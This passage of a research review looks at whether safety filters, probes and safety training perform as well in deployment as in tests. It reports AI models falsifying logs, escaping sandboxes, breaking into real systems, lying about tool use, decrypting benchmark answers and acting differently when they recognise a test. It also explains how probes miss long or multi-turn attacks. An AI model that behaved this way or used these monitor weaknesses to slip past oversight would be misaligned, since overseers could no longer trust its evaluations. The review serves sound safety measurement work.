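The 33.8% is a poor forecast of performance in deployment too. Young's new prompts were all single messages in English, written in styles that seemed likely to get past filters. Only 10 of the 145 were harmless, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 93%. Young recommends choosing filters mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. That would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which lost only 6.5 points but had low accuracy to begin with (56.2%) and misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts in the study.

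Researchers can test for this weakness more systematically by holding back whole collections of prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 collections containing about 105,000 harmful and harmless prompts. The filters were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. A standard test uses training and test prompts from the same collections. Fomin instead trained a probe on 17 of the collections, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each collection.

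AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, AUC fell from 99.6% in the standard test to 91.2% on unseen collections. Across four models, the fall ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Results for a single collection could vary far more. In one collection, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on a smaller model caught none.

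Most of the collections contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe can do well in the standard test by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. However, removing the features that seemed to depend on particular collections barely changed the results, so Fomin doesn't claim that this shortcut causes the gap.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) later found that it narrows when a short instruction after the user's message asks the model to classify that message. This raised AUC on unseen collections by up to about 4 points, but by much less for a model whose probe already scored well.

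A test on unseen collections still only approximates deployment. As Fomin points out, it will understate the drop in deployment if researchers built all the collections in similar ways. If the collections are unlike real traffic, the test could overstate or understate the drop.

### Long inputs and long conversations

A filter that recognises a harmful request in a short message may miss the same request in a long one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They trained most of the probes only on shorter prompts. To make the long test inputs, they placed harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of public code.

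| How the probe combines scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over the input | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over the input | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, with long inputs in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average in any short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The simplest probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores. If a request takes up 500 tokens of a 900,000-token input, it supplies less than 0.06% of the scores, so the average depends almost entirely on the surrounding code. Weighting the tokens by apparent relevance helped only a little.

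Two changes restored performance before deployment. One was to add long inputs to the training data, which made training 22 times as expensive. The other was to calculate a weighted average of the token scores in every ten-token window and use the highest average, which required no long training inputs. Using the highest score can cause false alarms, because longer harmless inputs contain more passages that might score highly. One probe that used the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs.

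Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini. Their long inputs were artificial, though, and real ones may be harder or easier. The probe they selected missed 26% of attacks in which the user's intent became clear only over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. Probes therefore need separate tests on inputs with many tokens and on conversations with many turns.

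Models' own refusals can also fail after one or two follow-up messages. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 scenarios in which a user describes a serious medical problem, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for help with medication. The user then asks two follow-up questions, such as what clinicians prescribe or what dose people take. Jamil and Schmitt chose these questions in advance and did not adapt them to the models' answers.

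The share of answers that gave unsafe guidance rose from 26.4% after the first message to 63.0% after the second, then fell to 53.1% after the third. Among conversations that began with a fully safe answer, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. This share ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two physicians checked a sample of the automated labels and agreed with 94.3% of them.

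These rates don't apply to health conversations in general, because every scenario combines a serious illness with a declared plan to self-treat. The models also ran without the standing instructions that a product would usually add. The comparison between turns is still informative, because it uses the same scenarios and models. A test of this kind of conversation that stopped after one message would have missed most of the failures.

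OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges a similar weakness in real use. It reports that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

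Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so how many unsafe answers remained is unclear. The same update gave ChatGPT short notes about safety concerns from a user's earlier conversations, but a test can't measure the benefit of those notes if every conversation starts with no history.

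### Languages, tools, other safeguards and model updates

Young cites earlier research in which filters consistently did worse on non-English text. Developers should therefore report results separately for each language that makes up a meaningful share of use.

Fomin could not run two of Meta's filters, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, on attacks against tool-using agents because the filters cannot represent tool descriptions. On ordinary text, LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests but only 27.4% of instructions hidden in material such as emails. A company building an email assistant would greatly overestimate the filter's protection if it relied on the first figure.

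Other safeguards can shrink a mitigation's effect even if the mitigation works as well as it did in the lab. Suppose a new filter blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful requests when tested alone. In the product, the model's safety training already makes it refuse 900 of those 1,000 requests, including 880 that the filter would also block. Adding the filter then reduces the number of harmful answers from 100 to 80, a 20% reduction, compared with 90% in the test.

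Updating a model can change the error rates of a filter that reads its internal activity. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained such filters, called probes, on one version of a model and set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the probes on a later version without changing the thresholds. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and, in the worst case, rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another case, the probe's scores shifted in the opposite direction, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

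AUC barely changed in any of these comparisons, because harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones, so a developer who tracked only AUC would have missed the problem. Shire and Kim restored the intended false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new version and resetting the threshold. Developers can do this after every update without labelling any new data.

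### Rare harms and false alarms

Even if a detector works as well in deployment as in the test, most of its alerts may be false. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, which is about the share of ChatGPT messages that show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the detector catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 99% of its alerts will be false.

| Out of 1 million messages | Number | Flagged |
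|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, or about 1 in 112. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, about 99% of alerts would be real. In general, if p is the share of messages that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

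Even catching all 100 harmful messages would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half the alerts to be real, false alarms would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 harmless messages. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 33,000 typical harmless messages with no false alarms. Many safety tests contain only a few hundred harmless prompts, far too few to show this.

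OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms because it would otherwise miss too many unsafe conversations. False alarms may be tolerable when the alerts are used only for measurement or human review, but a filter that blocked every flagged message would block 111 harmless messages for each harmful one.

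A developer would probably respond by raising the threshold, which would lower the detection rate below the 90% in the test report. The relevant detection rate is therefore the one at the threshold the developer will use. Kramár and colleagues allowed for this by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set their thresholds.

A second check can also help. If a slower model reviewed the 10,089 alerts with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, it would leave 81 real alerts and about 100 false ones. This assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes. The improvement will be smaller if the second tends to flag the same harmless messages as the first.

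### From refusals to prevented harm

The last feature to compare is the outcome. Tests usually count harmful answers, but a refusal doesn't necessarily prevent harm, because the user may get the same help from another chatbot, a search engine or a forum. A similar substitution occurred in the California vaccination trial.

Displacement probably matters more for some harms than others. Someone in a crisis may not be looking for harmful advice, so a better answer can help them directly. But someone determined to build a weapon will look elsewhere if a model refuses, so the refusal helps only if the other sources are worse, slower or riskier.

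A more direct approach is to measure what people can do with a model's help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) defines "harmful capability uplift" as the increase in people's ability to cause harm with a model over what they could do with ordinary tools. According to the paper, attack tests usually end once harmful text appears, without checking whether anyone could use it or could have found it online. The paper recommends comparing people who have ordinary tools such as web search, people who also have the AI model, and the model alone. The uplift is the second group's performance divided by the first's. Comparing the second group with the model alone shows how much the people contributed.

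A study of a mitigation would also need a group using the protected model. Suppose 30% of participants complete a task with web search and an unprotected model, and 20% complete it with web search alone. A filter that makes the model useless for the task would lower the success rate by about 10 percentage points. If participants could switch to an equally capable unprotected chatbot, the rate might stay near 30%. A study that forbade switching could measure the 10-point drop accurately but greatly overstate how much misuse the filter would prevent in deployment.

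Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2026 and found few uplift experiments. They criticised existing studies, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. They recommend recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm.

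Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so these experiments use safe stand-in tasks, and success on those may not predict success at the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking whether results on one safe task predict results on other, similar tasks. If nobody has measured displacement for a particular filter, its reduction in harmful answers is best treated as an upper limit on the deliberate misuse it prevents.

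## Checking whether the model acts differently when it recognises a test

A test can match real use in topics, length and tools and still give misleading results if the model can tell it is being tested. This is mainly a problem for mitigations that change the model itself. Safety training may teach a model what safety tests look like as well as how to behave better. If the model is more careful whenever it recognises a test, part of the measured improvement will not appear in ordinary use.

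### When awareness biases the effect

The measured effect of a mitigation can be accurate even if the model often recognises that it is being tested. Its accuracy depends on how the runs with the mitigation differ from the runs without it. In each of these invented cases, a mitigation cuts measured misbehaviour from 30% to 20%.

| What the mitigation does | Runs in which the model recognises the test | Misbehaviour when it doesn't | Misbehaviour when it does | Effect in real use |
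|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves behaviour everywhere | 50%, then 50% | 40%, then 30% | 20%, then 10% | 10 points |
| Only makes tests easier to recognise | 50%, then 100% | 40%, then 40% | 20%, then 20% | 0 points |
| Works only when the model recognises a test | 50%, then 50% | 40%, then 40% | 20%, then 0% | 0 points |

The last column is based on the assumption that the model never suspects a test in real use. This is nearly true for now, since OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT answers it sampled.

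Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, and d the number of points by which recognition lowers its misbehaviour. The measured effect is larger than the effect in real use by

a₁ × d₁ − a₀ × d₀

where 1 marks the arm with the mitigation and 0 the arm without it. The bias is zero if both quantities are the same in the two arms. This holds only for absolute effects. The mitigation that improves behaviour everywhere cuts misbehaviour by 33% in the test but by 25% in real use, because awareness has lowered the starting rate.

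A filter outside the model doesn't change how often the model recognises a test. But if the model behaves unusually well in tests, the filter has less to catch there, so tests may underestimate the filter's absolute effect.

### How training changes awareness

A model's awareness of being tested can rise during training even if nobody intends it to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reviewed the training of its reasoning model o3. During a stage meant only to improve capabilities, the share of safety-test runs in which the model said it was in a safety test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

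Smaller open models show a similar pattern. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a language model to check answers to an honesty benchmark for signs that the model answering knew it was being tested. They checked 3,000 answers from each version of Olmo3-32B. About 1% of answers from the version without later training showed any sign of awareness, compared with 6% from the final version, though nearly all of the final version's signs were weak or ambiguous. When researchers compare a model before and after almost any training, the two versions could therefore differ in how aware they are of being tested.

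In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues studied training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers don't want. According to OpenAI's account, they found that o3 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like an alignment test, and that these remarks causally influenced how often it misbehaved.

OpenAI used several of that study's scenarios to compare o3 at the end of its capability training with the version it released. It tracked what it calls metagaming, a broader kind of reasoning in which a model thinks about how it is graded or watched, whether or not it believes it is in a test. In one scenario, the model has recorded values above a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Between the two versions, misaligned actions in this scenario fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and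 metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%.

This could mean that the released model behaves well for good reasons, or that it has learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI has not yet been able to tell which. But silently recognising the test could explain such a large fall in misbehaviour only if the model did so in nearly every run. If it did so in half the runs, it misbehaved in at most 1.4% of the others. For that rate to reach 50%, it would have to recognise the test in at least 98.6% of runs.

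The results in the other scenarios were less encouraging. In an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a quiz where the model learns that a high score will block its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

### Experiments that raise or lower awareness

Counting the model's remarks about tests estimates a but not d. To measure d, researchers have to change the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same.

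Researchers can find a pattern of activity inside the model that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations, then suppress it to see whether the model behaves differently. This technique is called steering. ivanov quotes one such experiment from an Anthropic system card (a developer's safety report on a model). Suppressing one pattern made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misbehaviour, which suggests that the test results without steering were somewhat too favourable.

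If misbehaviour rises when a model is steered away from recognising a test, that is weaker evidence than it looks, because the suppressed pattern may also carry other things, such as general caution. Steering can also damage a model. In the experiments by Heidari and colleagues, strong steering sometimes made one model return empty answers. A fair check would apply equally strong steering in unrelated directions and see whether misbehaviour rises as much. Showing how a mitigation's effect changes also requires steering the model both with and without the mitigation.

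A cheaper way to change awareness is to tell the model that it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Here is how often two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable took the shortcut:

| Version | Without the line | With the line |
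|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement | 23 points | 46 points |

If the new version were a mitigation, its measured effect would double once the models were told they were in a test, and the relative cut would rise from 40% to 87%. This is the case in the invented table where a mitigation works better when the model recognises the test, although here it also works when nobody mentions a test.

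The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may work partly as an instruction, since it tells the model that someone cares how it behaves. The 34% probably includes some runs in which Fable 5.2 already suspected a test, so its rate with no suspicion could be higher. The design is still the right one, because it varies awareness in both arms, but it requires more runs. Measuring the difference between two effects takes about four times as many runs as measuring one effect with the same precision.

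Researchers can also lower awareness by making tests more realistic. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company for this purpose. This approach doesn't require changing the model's internals, but researchers still need to check whether the added realism lowered awareness equally in both arms.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is the hardest recent case to interpret. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model was less likely than before to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach.

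*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, an Anthropic evaluation that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weak sandbox and leaves something useful outside. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehave afterwards far less often than earlier models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

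Test awareness could explain the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.2 recognised the test in about 92% of scenarios. This assumes that it never misbehaves when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves as often as Mythos 5. Its overall rate was 3.1%, so if it recognised the test in only half of the scenarios, it misbehaved in at most 6.2% of the others, and most of the improvement would probably be real. This reasoning fails if the model mainly recognises the most tempting scenarios, because the others would then be a poor guide to how it acts when strongly tempted.

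Anthropic has published a measure of awareness, but from a different set of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural audits. A judge then scored whether awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The true rate of recognition may be higher, because this measure excludes cases where the model recognised a test but the judge saw no link to a choice. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they can solve more problems without visible reasoning.

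cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of awareness's effect on behaviour. This is a fair objection. A 43% rate could go with a large bias or with none.

The Fable experiment makes a large bias more plausible, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. peralice also tried Fable 5.2 on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap. It still took shortcuts, and it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, even though it cheated only about a third as often on peralice's own benchmark.

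Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs in UK AISI's tests. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

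### Awareness that does nothing or makes behaviour worse

A model may remark that it is being tested without this affecting what it does next. Before its later training, o3 reasoned about oversight in 54.9% of its runs on the log-falsification test and misbehaved in 95.2%, so it did both in at least half of them. In another scenario, a survey that decides whether the model gets upgrades, OpenAI found that reasoning about oversight became more common during capability training, while the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

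A model's remarks about being tested are also a poor measure of what it represents internally. Heidari and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real conversations. Every model had at least one layer where this worked better than chance. But the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19 in every model. In the models they steered, pushing the activity towards the test side did increase mentions of tests. They measured what the models said about tests, though, so these results don't show whether the models would have behaved differently.

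Some models behave worse when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model identified the web-search benchmark it was working on and decrypted the answers. A model that believes a scenario is fictional may also do things it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation without internet access.

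Those incidents don't prove that belief in the fiction caused the break-ins, because nobody ran the same tasks with models that knew the systems were real. The UK incident is also unclear, because the institute's researchers were unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If belief in a fiction does make models reckless, d is negative, and training that makes a model more suspicious of tests could look less effective than it is. Researchers therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a standard amount from every measured effect.

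### What to report for each arm

A study of a mitigation that changes the model should give:

- the share of runs in each arm in which the model mentions a test, counted by the same judge and checked against people's ratings
- an internal measure of awareness for each arm, if the researchers have access to the model's activity
- the rate of misbehaviour in each arm with awareness raised or lowered, alongside the ordinary rates
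- the exact wording or steering used to change awareness, and the result of a control that should leave awareness alone
- whether training penalised the model for mentioning tests

Penalising a model for remarking that it is being tested can stop the remarks without changing whether it recognises tests. OpenAI warns that training against a model's written reasoning, or against detectors of its internal activity, may teach it to avoid detection.

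Dropping every run in which the model mentions a test and comparing the rest can introduce a new bias. Suppose half the scenarios are tempting and lead to misbehaviour 60% of the time, while the other half are mild and do so 20% of the time. The old model recognises none of them as tests. The new model is just as prone to misbehave in real use, but it recognises all the tempting ones. After dropping those runs, researchers would compare 40% for the old model with 20% for the new one and report a 20-point improvement that doesn't exist. Dropping the same scenarios for both models would give 20% for each.

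## Forecasting deployment rates and checking them after release

A developer that already has a chatbot in use can avoid many of these mismatches by testing the next model on real conversations. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI, using a method called deployment simulation. It produces forecasts of how often the model will misbehave, which the developer can check after release.

### How deployment simulation works

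1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the list of behaviours and the grader's instructions for each, then grade the replies. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of how common it will be.
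5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as extremist material, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business accounts, users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

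### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stays the same as under GPT-5.2.
- They would be more accurate than forecasts based on hard test prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. To turn test scores into rates, the researchers used the relationship between the two in the three earlier models.
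- No new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After looking, they found and corrected two errors, both of which had favoured the simulation.

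| Forecasts | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Updated after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the two corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

In the final analysis, the simulation predicted deployment rates better than the hard prompts did (p = 0.047), but not significantly better than the assumption that rates stay the same (p = 0.66). The paper doesn't treat the first result as confirmatory, because the researchers made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts available when OpenAI released the model were not clearly better than either alternative.

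An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted. That conclusion assumes the audit detects any kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times. The only evidence for its sensitivity is that, when run on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it would have caught "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

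The forecasts for individual behaviours ranged from excellent to very poor. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
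| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly that lies about tools would triple, an increase that a forecast of unchanged rates would have missed. But its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, while using the old rate as the forecast would have been only about three times too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases.

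The simulation's most favourable result was in predicting whether disallowed-content rates would rise or fall from one release to the next. Among rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect test score, so the test predicted no change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, about what guessing would achieve.

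A developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the 92% doesn't apply to every forecast. It is still some evidence that the simulation can detect large changes, which are the most likely to affect a release decision.

### Errors from the environment and from the traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from the old ones. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after release by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. That gives three rates:

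- A: GPT-5.4 simulated on openings from GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast)
- B: GPT-5.4 simulated on openings from its own conversations
- C: GPT-5.4 in real use

The ratio A/B gives the error from the change in traffic, and B/C gives the error from the environment. Their product, A/C, is the total error, so the two errors can cancel. If the change in traffic doubles the forecast and the environment halves it, the forecast will look perfect.

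The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because developers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. To reduce the traffic error, they suggest using the most recent conversations available.

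Forecasting is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to outside systems, and letting an unreleased model act on real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to tell the real continuation of a session from the simulated one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of this extra material.

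Checking forecasts also requires keeping the measurements comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 in 100,000 of the model's replies would break the harassment policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation used for forecasting had since changed too much to validate the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. It forecasts a rate of 8.6 in 100,000 for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but finds no significant change in harassment between the two models. Most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 presumably comes from changes in the measurement. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the old simulation and graders until it has checked the forecast.

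### How often a simulation looks like a test

Real openings also give models fewer signs that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It often recognized the traditional tests by their format, such as an exam-style question.

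GPT-5.2's reasoning showed a similar difference between tests and production. In two groups of alignment tests, it reasoned explicitly that it was being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in production. It reasoned about oversight in 62% and 76% of runs in the same two groups, compared with 0.12% of production conversations. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates on all three measures.

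In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations. A new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the figures don't rule out that it might notice the change of style.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't see a company's private conversations, but they can replay the openings of conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these openings to each of three models. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

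*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. The WildChat forecast for GPT-5.1's calculator hacking roughly matched the real rate, although the model in the original conversations did not show this behavior. But forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so WildChat is a poor basis for testing a mitigation meant for agents or long conversations.

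Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Their ranking of the 11 models that also had published Petri scores was almost identical to Petri's (a rank correlation of 0.97), even though Petri deliberately provokes serious misbehaviour. They suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures. Someone assessing a mitigation against rare, serious misbehaviour shouldn't rely on either ranking until researchers know which explanation is right.

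### From a rate to an effect

All these forecasts predict how often a model misbehaves, but they don't measure how much a mitigation helps. GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2 in many ways, so even a perfect forecast of its misbehavior rates wouldn't show how much any one safeguard contributed.

To estimate a mitigation's effect, a developer has to replay the same openings to the model with and without it, keeping the tools, graders and all other safeguards the same. A filter is easy to switch off, but testing safety training requires a copy of the model trained without it, and several training runs of each kind if the results vary between runs. The developer should also check that test awareness is equally low in both conditions, since a difference could bias the estimate.

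Comparing simulated rates with and without a mitigation removes some of the simulation's errors. Suppose a mitigation cuts a behaviour from 30 to 15 in 100,000 replies in deployment, but the simulation captures only a third of cases, so it shows a fall from 10 to 5. The simulation correctly shows a 50% relative reduction, but it puts the absolute reduction at 5 in 100,000 instead of 15. If the share of cases it misses differs with and without the mitigation, the relative reduction will be wrong too.

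OpenAI already compares whole models by simulating both. For its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, rather than with GPT-5.5's real rates. OpenAI predicted that the new model would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer unsafe replies on mental health. It used a 10% significance threshold and didn't correct for testing many categories, so either change could be due to chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing versions of Astra trained with and without one part of its safety training would show how much of that improvement the part explains.

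Such comparisons need many conversations. Suppose a filter on a model's replies halves the rate of harmful replies from 10 to 5 in 100,000. The developer can generate one set of replies and count the harmful ones that the filter blocks. About 160,000 conversation openings would give an 80% chance of a significant result. Safety training changes every reply, so the developer has to generate separate replies from the models with and without it. The same chance of a significant result could then need up to about 470,000 openings for each model.

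### Rare harms and later turns

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but it would occur about 100 times a month in a service with a billion monthly conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversation openings more heavily, then reweighting the results. Suppose harmful replies occur 10 times in 100,000, and a classifier can pick out the 1% of openings that produce 90% of them. A random sample of 100,000 openings would yield about 10 harmful replies, while a sample with 50,000 from the risky 1% and 50,000 from the rest would yield about 450. Weighting each group by its share of real traffic would then give an estimated rate with about half the standard error of the random sample's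 estimate. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the openings the classifier labeled safe. This method can't find harms that arise only from a capability the old model lacked, because no past conversation includes it.

Deployment simulation also generates only one reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates of overall rates, but the missing turns may matter more for estimates of a mitigation's effect. A model that responds well to the first sign of distress may prevent the conversation from ever reaching a dangerous point. The simulation doesn't capture this prevention because the old model has already written the earlier replies. It also misses cases where the new model's refusal would have led the user to rephrase the request until the model complied.

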